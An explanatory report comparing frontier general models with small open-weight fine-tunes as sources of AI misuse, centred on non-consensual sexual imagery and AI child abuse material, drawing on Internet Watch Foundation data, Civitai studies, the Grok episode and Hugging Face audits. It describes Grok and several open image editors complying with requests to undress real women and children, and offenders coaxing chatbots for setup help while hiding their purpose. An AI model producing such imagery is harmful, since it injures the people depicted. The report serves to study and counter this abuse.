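# Does AI misuse risk come from frontier general models or small community fine-tunes?

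## What is being compared?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Known cases include voice cloning for telephone fraud and sexual images of people made without their consent. Governments and researchers disagree about which kind of model deserves the most attention as a source of such harm. Much of AI safety policy starts from frontier models, which are general models (built for many tasks) at or near the highest capability of their time. Hotlines that remove abuse imagery and researchers who study it more often point to community fine-tunes, which are openly downloadable models that individuals have cheaply adapted with a small dataset.

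The first position became official in November 2023, at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, 28 countries and the European Union placed "particular safety risks" at the "frontier" of AI and expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The strongest version of the argument is that a general model that matches specialists in many fields can help with many kinds of harm, including a few where a single success would be a catastrophe. Its developers do not fully understand its abilities and so cannot predict them well. As each generation becomes more capable, the worst thing a user could do with it gets worse too. The most capable general models would then carry the greatest misuse risk even if nobody had yet caused a disaster with one. In the *International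 AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also concentrate on risks at the frontier. They report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. However, the Bletchley governments' definition of the frontier also includes narrow AI with comparably dangerous capabilities.

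The second position concerns misuse that has already happened, above all sexual imagery. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) can mean any sexual photo or video made or distributed without the consent of the person shown, including a leaked private photograph. In the debate about AI, the term more narrowly means sexual images of real people made or altered with AI without their consent. AI CSAM is child sexual abuse material made or altered with AI. A sexual image of a real child altered with AI fits both definitions. A wholly synthetic sexual image of a child who does not exist is AI CSAM, and illegal in the UK, but it is not NCII because it shows no real person. A nudify app is an app or website that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image. It is a finished product that requires no technical skill to use.

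*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) attributes the surge in such imagery after 2022 mainly to a few image models. Their developers had trained them on web data that included pornography, released them for anyone to download and safeguarded them poorly. The paper calls fine-tuned derivatives, rather than the original models, "a major contributor to misuse". The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, reached a similar view from its own casework. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) calls openly downloadable systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material with AI.

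Neither source quite supports the strongest version of the claim, that cheap adaptations of open models cause most recorded misuse. A major contributor may account for less than half, and both works are about sexual imagery, whereas Bengio and colleagues also document AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and identity theft. The claim is also compatible with the one about frontier models, because it concerns what people have done, while the frontier claim concerns what they might become able to do.

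### How people train and adapt a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Together the weights largely determine what the model produces from a given input. Training finds good values for the weights. A program feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, then repeats this across billions or trillions of examples.

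The first round, pre-training, produces a base model and uses most of the computing power. Bengio and colleagues estimate that it occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers measure this computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Some laws attach duties to a model or its developer once training passes a set number of FLOP, known as a compute threshold.

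Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training that starts from a base model's finished weights. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who fine-tunes an image generator on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. Developers also use fine-tuning to train models to refuse harmful requests. Because this training only changes the weights, anyone else who can alter the weights can train the refusals away.

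Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, which means that each adapted version is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way around this, which they named low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W untouched and learns a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

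new weights = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The person doing the training chooses the rank r, which is far smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. B starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Training then changes A and B while W stays frozen.

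For example, a 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, B has 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries and A has the same number, so the add-on has 131,072 trainable numbers, 0.8% of the original. However, training can only find corrections with a rank of 16 or less, because BA can never have a higher rank. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that a low-rank change is enough to adapt a model to a new task. On the language models they tested, the results matched or beat full fine-tuning. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the file for one adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, instead of 35 terabytes.

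The add-on is useless without its base model. Even with LoRA, adapting GPT-3 took 350 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, far beyond any home computer. Popular image generators are much smaller, and Hawkins and colleagues found that consumer-grade machines are enough to adapt them. "Small" therefore describes only the fine-tuning, the last step in a longer process whose expensive part a company has already paid for.

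### Who controls access

Whether outsiders can adapt a model in this way depends on what access its developer gives them. Users of a hosted model send requests to the operator's servers and get back answers, but they never receive the weights. The operator can filter requests and outputs, keep logs, suspend accounts and fix a fault for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machine and alter them. Nobody filters or logs what happens there unless the user chooses to, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face, where people share base models and fine-tunes, can delete a file they host but not the copies people have already downloaded.

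Many writers, including the Internet Watch Foundation, say "open source" when "open weight" would be more exact. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) explains that in AI, "open source" mainly means open weight. A fully open release would also include the training data and code, which most developers don't publish.

The line between hosted and open-weight models is not always clear. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on the company's servers, so adapting a model does not always require downloading it. Open-weight models can also run in the cloud. The Internet Watch Foundation notes that "cloud-based" describes how a model is deployed, not whether its weights are public. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model on a server and offer it to others under their own rules, or with no rules at all.

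Comparing frontier models with community fine-tunes combines two questions: how capable and general a model is, and who controls access to it. Considering them separately gives four combinations.

| | Hosted | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| **General, at or near the frontier** | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
| **Small or specialised** | A nudify app that runs a fine-tune on its own server | A LoRA add-on for Stable Diffusion that reproduces one person's likeness |

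Many discussions leave out large open-weight general models. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it third in overall intelligence, behind two hosted models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By late November Moonshot had also released the weights of an even larger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models of this kind have nearly the abilities that worry the Bletchley governments, but they lack the central control that a hosted service allows.

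Kimi K3 is still too large for most individuals to run. At the two bytes per weight that the GPT-3 figures imply, it would fill 5.6 terabytes, sixteen times as much as GPT-3. Those who can run it are mostly organisations with data centres, but there are many of them. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that demand forced Moonshot to stop taking new subscribers three days after the model's launch, and that releasing the weights would allow other organisations to host and modify it themselves. Once the weights are released, Moonshot's capacity limits and rules for its users don't bind others who run the model.

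The nudify app is the reverse case. Its operator sees every request and could refuse any of them, but the app's business is to grant them. Central control reduces misuse only if the controller wants to prevent it and does the job properly. Kamachee and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Grok, xAI's hosted general model. In late December 2025, users misused its image-editing feature on photographs of real people on a large scale.

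Most arguments about frontier models and fine-tunes compare the top left of the table with the bottom right, which differ in both factors. If fine-tunes of open models turn up more often in abuse cases, we can't tell from that comparison alone whether this is because they are cheap to specialise or because nobody is in a position to refuse a user. The other two combinations help separate these explanations. The categories can also overlap. Somebody with enough hardware could fine-tune Kimi K3, producing a model that is both an adapted open model and a near-frontier one.

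### Three meanings of "risk"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "risk", which people use for at least three different quantities.

Recorded incidents are cases that a hotline, court, researcher or database has logged. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. It logged 3,443 such videos that year, against 13 the year before. The foundation cautions on its statistics page, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, that the video total depends partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports. A steep rise can reflect both more abuse and more effective searching. Hawkins and colleagues counted models instead of pictures, and found almost 35,000 public model variants made to depict identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads. One downloaded file may yield thousands of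 images or none, so their total cannot be converted into a number of victims.

Total harm also includes harm that nobody has recorded. The Internet Watch Foundation believes that much AI CSAM is out of its view, on offline devices and in encrypted networks. Surveys can find some of the harm that hotlines miss. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. That is roughly 350 people, though such a survey misses victims who never learn that the images exist. Unrecorded harm may also come from a different mix of models than recorded harm, because the operator of a hosted model can log each request, while a model on a private laptop need not leave any trace outside it.

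Risk can mean expected future harm. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The usual way to combine them is to multiply the two for each possible outcome and add up the results, so an outcome that has never occurred can account for most of the total if it is severe enough. The claim about frontier models is about risk in this sense, while the claim about fine-tunes rests on recorded incidents. The absence of any AI-assisted epidemic so far is therefore weak evidence against the claim about frontier models. Nor does a high estimate of harm from a future epidemic change how many people fine-tunes have already harmed.

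For decisions about a particular model, many researchers prefer a fourth quantity, marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Sexual forgeries are older than generative AI, for instance, but Kamachee and colleagues recount that making a convincing one in Photoshop took considerable time and experience. The image models of 2022 made it faster and easier. Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. The first open-weight image generator added a great deal of risk compared with a world without image generators, but one more fine-tune adds very little to a site that already offers thousands of similar files, unless it depicts someone whom no earlier file did. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can still add up to a substantial increase in total risk.

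## What links synthetic sexual abuse to fine-tuned open models?

The most direct evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts examine the material. In 2025 it recorded 491 reports containing realistic AI CSAM, up from 193 in 2024. Those reports led to 8,029 images and videos. Of the 3,443 videos, 65% were Category A, the most severe class in UK law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images. AI material is still a small part of what the foundation's hotline handles.

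The evidence linking these images to fine-tuned models comes from what offenders trade with each other, since an image may not reveal which model produced it. In December 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 models on a dark web forum, which people reach through software that hides their identity. Some models reproduced the likeness of known abuse victims, child actors, influencers or young sports stars, while others specialised in particular kinds of sexual content. In 2024, the foundation had described an offender who shared links to fine-tuned models of 128 victims. Its analysts believe this person is still active.

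A hotline can ask a website to take down a picture of a victim, but anyone who has a model trained to depict that child can keep making new pictures on a computer with no internet connection. Analysts have found free, downloadable LoRAs that offenders trained on childhood abuse images of a woman now in her twenties. The foundation says LoRA is driving the rapid spread of AI CSAM because the add-ons are cheap to train and easy to share.

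The 202 models show that offenders have a ready supply of fine-tunes, but they come from one forum, and their number cannot be used to work out how many images have been made. Some discussions of model-making on such forums have drawn tens of thousands of views, which suggests wide interest, though one person may view a discussion many times.

### Why offenders avoid hosted services

The Internet Watch Foundation calls open systems the "tool of choice" for making AI CSAM and attributes this partly to the lack of restrictions on the user. Offenders can also train an open model on illegal images that no reputable company would accept.

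Offenders also avoid hosted models because they fear getting caught, since the operator can hand its logs to the police. Analysts have seen forum members warn each other against cloud services such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, and some forums ban people who try to use these services to make synthetic sexual abuse material. Members say they worry about surveillance, data retention and having a request traced back to them.

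According to the foundation, open models typically take more expertise to install than hosted services and lag several months behind commercial models in sophistication, although the gap is narrowing. Offenders use them anyway. When analysts surveyed one forum in 2024, they judged 90% of its AI images realistic enough to fall under the same law as photographs. This suggests that once a model is good enough for this crime, anonymity and control matter more to offenders than further improvements.

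Hosted general models can still contribute indirectly. Analysts found forum users discussing how to get technical advice from public chatbots on installing and adjusting local image generators without revealing their purpose. In such cases, an open model generates the abusive image, but the chatbot makes it easier for an unskilled person to produce.

The "tool of choice" judgment rests on analysts' observations, not a measured share of AI CSAM. Measuring that share would require identifying the model behind each item in a representative sample. The Internet Watch Foundation's explanation for the rise in videos also rests on observation. Several open-weight video models came out in 2025, and its analysts saw offenders adopt them immediately, but the foundation notes that this shift "is not something we record".

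The observation also comes from an unusual group. People who join dark-web forums are likely to be more worried about detection than most, and more willing to learn how to run a model themselves. Some people who seek out AI CSAM do use hosted services. In 2025 the hotline found companion sites that offered explicit chats with simulated child characters and could generate criminal images. Members of the public had reached them by clicking on advertisements on mainstream social media. Forum members may therefore distrust operators who might report them more than they distrust remote servers in general.

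### Models of real people on public sites

Fine-tunes that depict adults are easier to count, because people shared them openly until Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. Hawkins and colleagues used the site's API to collect every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. Their total of almost 35,000 comes from the 34,439 models they found, 80% of which had a LoRA tag. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image generator that users can adapt cheaply. People uploaded almost 2,400 models in December 2024 alone.

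The tag also covers people who are not film stars. Over 1,000 of the models also had Instagram tags, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. A total of 2,804 accounts had uploaded at least one model. About half had uploaded exactly one, and a single account had uploaded 975.

To see whom such models depict, the researchers collected a second sample of 15,349 variants of Flux and Stable Diffusion, the other main family of open-weight image generators. They took these from Civitai and Hugging Face, left out rarely downloaded files, and read each name and description. Just over 2,000 of the variants depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. The larger collection of 35,000 models was probably just as lopsided, since 97 of its 100 most downloaded models depicted women.

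*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports nearly the same total using a different label. The study covers 40.6 million images and 231,252 models from Civitai, up to January 2025. Only 9,948 of the models could generate images on their own. The other 221,304 were add-ons such as LoRAs, and 33,804 of these, or 15%, were flagged as models of a "person of interest". The two totals must largely describe the same files, so adding them together would count most models twice. But because they are so close, it is less likely that careless tagging produced either one.

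Wagner and Cetinic also tried to identify the people. They extracted names from the file names and asked three language models who each person was, keeping an answer only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men.

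This method can only recognise people with a public record, so it would miss a classmate or former partner. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, warned that sites like Civitai give a stalker or abusive ex-partner with enough photographs the tools to make sexual images of ordinary people. Somebody with that aim can keep the resulting model private, so such models are probably rare on public sites anyway. The public totals are therefore better evidence about celebrities than about private victims.

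Making one of these models takes little effort. Hawkins and colleagues found makers who reported using as few as 20 photographs, although some of the most popular models were trained on about 200. An online tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on consumer hardware. These figures come from people who make and promote such models, and the researchers did not train any themselves. A model made quickly may also be worse than one made carefully. But thousands of people have uploaded these models, so the skill can't be very rare.

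### From a likeness to a sexual image

A model of a real person can produce an ordinary portrait, so the model alone is not NCII. Neither team generated images with these models to test what else they could produce. Most have no sexual purpose, judging by their labels. Of the 34,439 models that Hawkins and colleagues collected from Civitai, 14.5% had the tag "sexy", and well under 1% had an openly explicit tag. In the sample they labelled by hand, about 12% of the models of real people (257) also counted as sexual, usually because they depicted adult performers.

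Labels probably understate sexual use, because uploaders had a reason to avoid sexual ones. At the time, Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people but allowed models of them, as long as the pictures advertising a model were not explicit. Some uploaders still noted in their descriptions that a model tended to produce nudity.

A likeness model also doesn't need to have learned anything sexual. Gorwa and Veale point out that Civitai made it easy to combine a model of a real person with another made for pornography. Neither file would look like a tool for NCII when judged separately. Wagner and Cetinic found several add-ons for sexual content among the 30 most downloaded, including one with about 363,000 downloads whose name refers to nudifying.

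Many of the general-purpose models on the site also tended to sexualize women. Wagner and Cetinic used each of the ten most downloaded standalone models to generate one image of a woman and one of a man under identical settings. Most of the women were nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The test was small, but it suggests that someone who added a woman's likeness to one of these models might get a sexual image without asking for it.

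The training data suggest the same link. The files of some of the 40,000 most downloaded models still contained the captions of their training images. About half of these included at least one sexual term, and roughly 5.6% included terms that usually refer to sexualised minors. However, software writes many such captions, often with vocabulary from a site for anime drawings, and anime characters are among the most common subjects on Civitai. The captions are therefore better evidence of how common sexual training material was than of how many models could produce realistic abuse. The trend in images published on Civitai has a similar limitation. The share rated sexual or otherwise mature rose from 41% to 80% between January 2023 and December 2024, but these ratings also cover violence, and many of the images show nobody real.

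Civitai's "bounties", public requests that offer a reward for a model or image, are evidence of what users wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA, so most of these users wanted a tool they could reuse and share rather than a single picture. Rewards averaged only $6.00 for sexual or mature requests and $5.30 for the rest, although some users seem to have paid more outside the system.

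Of all the requests, 323 were for depictions of real people, 289 of them women. Only 24 of the 323 were classed as explicit. Sexual or mature material made up 48% of all requests, so explicit requests about real people were about 1% of the sexual ones. This is the best available evidence against assuming that most sexual use of such sites targets real people.

The figure of 24 may well be too low. Ghosh and colleagues used a language model to find requests about real people. Because the model would not process very explicit pictures, they gave it only the titles and descriptions of requests with mature images, so they could have missed requests that identified their target only in a picture. The site's rules also gave users a reason not to write down what they wanted, and somebody who asked for an innocent likeness could add the sexual content later. Ghosh and colleagues stress that they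 studied the requests, not users' motives or what they did with the results. The number of requests that led to NCII could be anywhere from the 24 explicit ones to well above all 323, if many requests hid their target.

### Which open video models dominate sexual content?

Most of the evidence so far concerns still images. For video, Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which open-weight models people use most for sexual content. They started with ten model families that had each passed 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They counted search results for each family on six Reddit forums (three devoted to sexual content), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models. They also counted finished videos on Civitai.

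The table covers the four families that the paper identifies as disproportionately used for sexual content. The first figure in each cell is the family's share of all ten families' sexual results, and the figure in brackets is its share of their other results.

| Model family | Mentions on Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% (15.8%) | 62.0% (41.2%) | 94.1% (90.6%) |
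| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% (24.0%) | 7.8% (8.8%) | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% (8.7%) | 15.9% (23.7%) | 4.9% (3.3%) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (10.9%) | 5.9% (2.5%) | 1.0% (6.1%) |

Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leads on Civitai by a wide margin and comes second to Stable Video Diffusion on Reddit. On Reddit, its share of sexual results is about two and a half times its share of non-sexual results, which suggests that people particularly favour it for sexual content. On Civitai, the two shares are almost equal. Wan 2.x produced most of the sexual videos there because it produced most of the videos of any kind.

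The figures don't compare open models with hosted ones, because all ten families are open-weight. When Kamachee and colleagues ran a similar search for Grok Imagine, it accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions in their Reddit sample, so leaving out hosted models omits a noticeable share of these discussions. Counting search results is also a crude measure, because a post that complains about a model counts as much as one that shares a video made with it. Short search terms such as "Wan" and "SVD" could also match unrelated posts.

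A more serious weakness is that the researchers counted all sexual content as a proxy for NCII. They had good reasons, since searching for NCII itself is legally and ethically hazardous, and the people who make it tend to hide it. They acknowledge that some AI pornography consists of cartoons, although they saw no sign that any of these video models was used mainly to make them. But realistic videos can also show people who don't exist, or adults who agreed to appear.

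How much this matters depends on whether the mix is the same for every model. Let s be a model's share of all sexual videos, and p the fraction of its sexual videos that are NCII. Then

share of NCII = (s × p) / (sum of s × p over all models)

A model's share of NCII equals its share of sexual videos, s, only if the fraction of its sexual videos that are NCII, p, matches the average for the other models combined. Suppose a model makes 62% of all sexual videos. If 5% of its sexual videos were NCII, against 15% for the other models combined, its share of NCII would be 0.031 / (0.031 + 0.057), or about 35%. The 5% and 15% are invented, and nobody has measured the real fractions. If NCII is a small part of sexual content, as it was among the paid requests on Civitai, small differences in p between models could change how they rank by share of NCII. The results for Wan 2.x are good evidence that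 it dominates pornography made with open models on Civitai, but weaker evidence about its share of abuse.

### How much depends on the fine-tuning?

Much of this evidence concerns open-weight models in general, not just fine-tunes. The foundation's phrase "tool of choice" refers to open systems as a whole. Kamachee and colleagues count a base model and all its derivatives as one family, so the 62% for Wan 2.x doesn't separate people who used the original from those who used a fine-tune.

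A base model trained on pornography can produce sexual images, and a fine-tune can make those images depict a particular person. If the developer removed pornography from the training data, users must first fine-tune the ability back in. Sexual use of Stable Diffusion was far lower for the version trained on data filtered this way. So even when a community fine-tune is the last step before an abusive image, the developer's earlier choices partly determine how much work that step takes.

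Offenders may also be less dependent on separate fine-tunes than before. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that they used to rely on add-ons such as LoRAs to reproduce a specific child's likeness, but that some newer models can do so from a single reference image without further training. The number of fine-tunes in circulation could therefore fall while the abuse keeps growing.

Investigators who seize a suspect's computer may be able to tell which model was used, but the two police cases that the Internet Watch Foundation describes provide little evidence that offenders rely on fine-tunes. In 2024 a British court convicted Hugh Nelson, who had turned ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images and sold some of them. According to the police, he used an AI function in Daz 3D, a commercial computer graphics program. In February 2025 Europol supported an operation across 19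 countries against a group that distributed wholly AI-generated CSAM, which led to 25 arrests and identified 273 suspects. The foundation doesn't say which models the group used. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often offenders use fine-tunes, but the Nelson case shows that an offender can make and sell this material without downloading a community fine-tune.

The image files themselves sometimes hold better evidence. Their metadata can name the model, the software and any LoRA used to make them, and counting these across a large sample would come closest to measuring the contribution of fine-tunes. But offenders can delete the metadata, and those who do may use different tools from those who don't. Deletion also affects the totals. The foundation's analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so they would count a sufficiently realistic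 image as a photograph if its metadata had been removed.

The case for fine-tunes is therefore strongest on supply. By early 2025, anyone could download ready-made models of thousands of real people, nearly all of them women, from a public website, or offer a few dollars for a new one. Offenders were privately trading similar models of abused children. Hotline analysts found the technique in widespread use on forums, where they saw illegal material but did not sample it systematically. Academics also found it in widespread use on public sites, using systematic counts, though they could not see what people did with the files. Because the two kinds of evidence have different flaws, together they make it very likely that fine-tuned open models are a major source of AI sexual abuse imagery. Neither shows what percentage of the imagery comes from these models, and the public counts stop before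 Civitai's ban and before the newer models that need no fine-tuning.

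## Do general models produce the same abuse without fine-tuning?

A LoRA made to depict one person stores that person's appearance in an add-on file, so somebody has to train a new one for each victim. An image-editing model takes the likeness from a photograph the user uploads, so the same model can alter a picture of anyone without further training. The user describes a change, and the model redraws part of the picture while keeping the rest, including the face.

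Misusing image models used to take more work. Kamachee and colleagues recount that people first misused Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, mainly to depict celebrities. A month later, a fine-tuning method called DreamBooth let users teach the model a new face from three to five pictures. Others used inpainting, in which a model fills in a chosen region of an existing photograph. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) points out that by 2026, most general models that handle both text and images could edit a photograph from a written request. Whether such a model makes sexual edits depends on what it learned in training and what its operator blocks.

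### The Grok episode

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Users can ask it questions there or request changes to images, and it posts the results publicly. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. Many used it to undress women and children in photographs, or to put them in bikinis or sexual poses.

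Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January. It had posted 311,762 in the previous nine days, so output rose about fourteenfold. These totals come from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X, and include every image, sexual or not. On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement on the site, though he did not mention the images.

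On 8 January (9 January according to The Independent), X began allowing only paying users to create images through Grok's X account, and the number of images fell significantly. On 14 January, when regulators in several countries were already investigating, X added technical restrictions and said that nobody would be able to ask the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

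Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction, Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions also didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also mentions reports that the standalone app was still undressing real people.

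The episode is a clear example of abuse without a community fine-tune. Users didn't download a model, train anything or install special software. They made their requests on a public social network, so they were evidently not deterred by the fear of being traced that keeps members of dark-web forums away from hosted services.

Central control allowed X's first restriction to cut the number of images across the whole site at once. But X did not impose it until eight days after the surge began, by which time Grok had posted millions of images.

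Other hosted general models had avoided abuse on this scale. When OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it filtered sexual material out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, and checked the model's output. Researchers later got around some of these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people. The comparison is imperfect because DALL-E 2 was less capable than Grok and had no social network attached to it. Still, it suggests that being general and hosted doesn't determine how much abuse a model produces.

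### How many sexualised images did Grok make?

Three groups examined the images that Grok posted on X. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to pick out images containing women from a set of 525,000, and another to classify whether those images were sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates technology platforms, published the earliest figures during the surge, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

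| | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 posted from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 from an 11-day period starting on 29 December | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, in findings published on 5 January | People in minimal attire | 53%, with no estimated total |

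The results are closer than they look. AI Forensics reported that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Multiplying 53% by 81% gives 43% of all images, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found. Conger and colleagues' figure is deliberately conservative and excludes men and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a broader definition and a slightly longer period. These differences probably explain most of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million.

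The estimate for children rests on far fewer images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the centre's table, which lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, 101 of them likely to show children. The extrapolation is simple:

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

The published estimate is 23,338. Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X, so one more or one fewer image of a child in the sample would have changed the estimate by about 231.

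Another random sample of the same size would probably have contained a slightly different number of images of children. For a rare category like this one, the typical variation is about the square root of the count, here about 10. A 95% range extends roughly twice that far in each direction, from 81 to 121 images in the sample, or about 19,000 to 28,000 on X. For all sexualised images, the range is much narrower relative to the total, about 2.97 to 3.03 million, because the sample contained nearly 13,000 of them.

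These ranges account for random sampling error but not for mistakes in classifying the images, which matter most when a category is rare. If reviewers wrongly labelled one in a thousand of the other images as a sexualised child, they would add about 20 false cases. They could also miss children who look older, because nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old from a picture, especially one that a model has altered.

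It's also not entirely clear who classified the images. The centre describes the analysis as AI-assisted in its table, but a spokesperson calls the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Both could be true if staff checked labels that software had suggested. The centre also found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January, the day after the second restriction.

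AI Forensics reported that 2% of its images depicted people who seemed to be 18 or younger, about four times the centre's share for children. The figures are compatible because the 2% includes 18-year-olds and young people in ordinary clothes. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages.

### What counted as sexualised?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted an image as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. The published totals combine bikini pictures with far more explicit ones, so we can't tell from them how many images showed nudity or sexual acts.

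None of the three groups established whether the people shown had consented. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves, following Musk's example, and some images may have shown people who don't exist. But many clearly showed real women who had not agreed. One of them wrote to Grok on 5 January that she "didn't give you my permission". The 3 million images therefore include a large but unknown amount of NCII.

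For the same reasons, the estimate that Grok produced 23,000 such images of children in 11 days can't be compared directly with the 8,029 items of AI CSAM that the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed in 2025. The foundation's analysts assess each item against British criminal law, and a picture of a child in swimwear might not meet that standard.

The totals are also too low because they leave out everything that users generated privately in Grok's app or on its website. It is hard to tell from them how widely the images spread. Conger and colleagues compare the totals with one of the largest forums for fake sexual media, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Those videos were explicit and many of Grok's images were not, so the two numbers measure different things. But Grok posted its images on a mainstream social network, whereas the forum's visitors had to seek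 out its videos.

### Open image editors on Hugging Face

Grok was a hosted model owned by one company. AI Forensics later tested whether openly available image editors would also undress people without the user adapting them. It ran the tests on Hugging Face, which hosts model files and also demos called Spaces, where anyone can run a model in a web browser, usually for free.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) describe three tests in *Unmoderated by Design*. For the first, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked demos in each of 14 categories on 25 June 2026. They then used a language model to search the source code of those that produced images or video for safeguards. Only 3% of these image and video demos checked the output before showing it to the user, and none checked the request or the uploaded image.

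Reading the code doesn't show whether a developer trained the model itself to refuse, or whether an outside service filters the requests a demo sends it. The researchers therefore ran a second, more direct test on the nine models behind Hugging Face's top-ranked image-editing demos. They gave each model the same plain request to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph. Seven complied, although the researchers made no attempt to get around safeguards.

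Nine models are a small sample, but they were the ones a visitor to that category would see first. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026), a news report on the audit, contrasts them with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which refuse this kind of request. So the most capable public image editors were harder to misuse than free demos on a model-hosting site.

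### What did users ask the editors to do?

For the third test, the researchers set up their own image-editing demos and recorded what people asked for. The demos were decoys that always returned an error message instead of an image, and the researchers kept no information about users' accounts or devices. In one week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A language model classified the submissions, and the researchers checked a subset of its decisions by hand.

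Of these requests, about 789 (73%) were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, which is around 655 requests, or 61% of all requests. Women were 95% of the people targeted this way. The rest included ordinary tasks such as removing a background or restoring an old picture.

About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or 53, targeted a minor, which would be 4.9% of all requests. A follow-up note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), gives that share as up to 4.5%. The two figures differ by only a few requests, but as with Grok, judging age from a picture leaves room for error.

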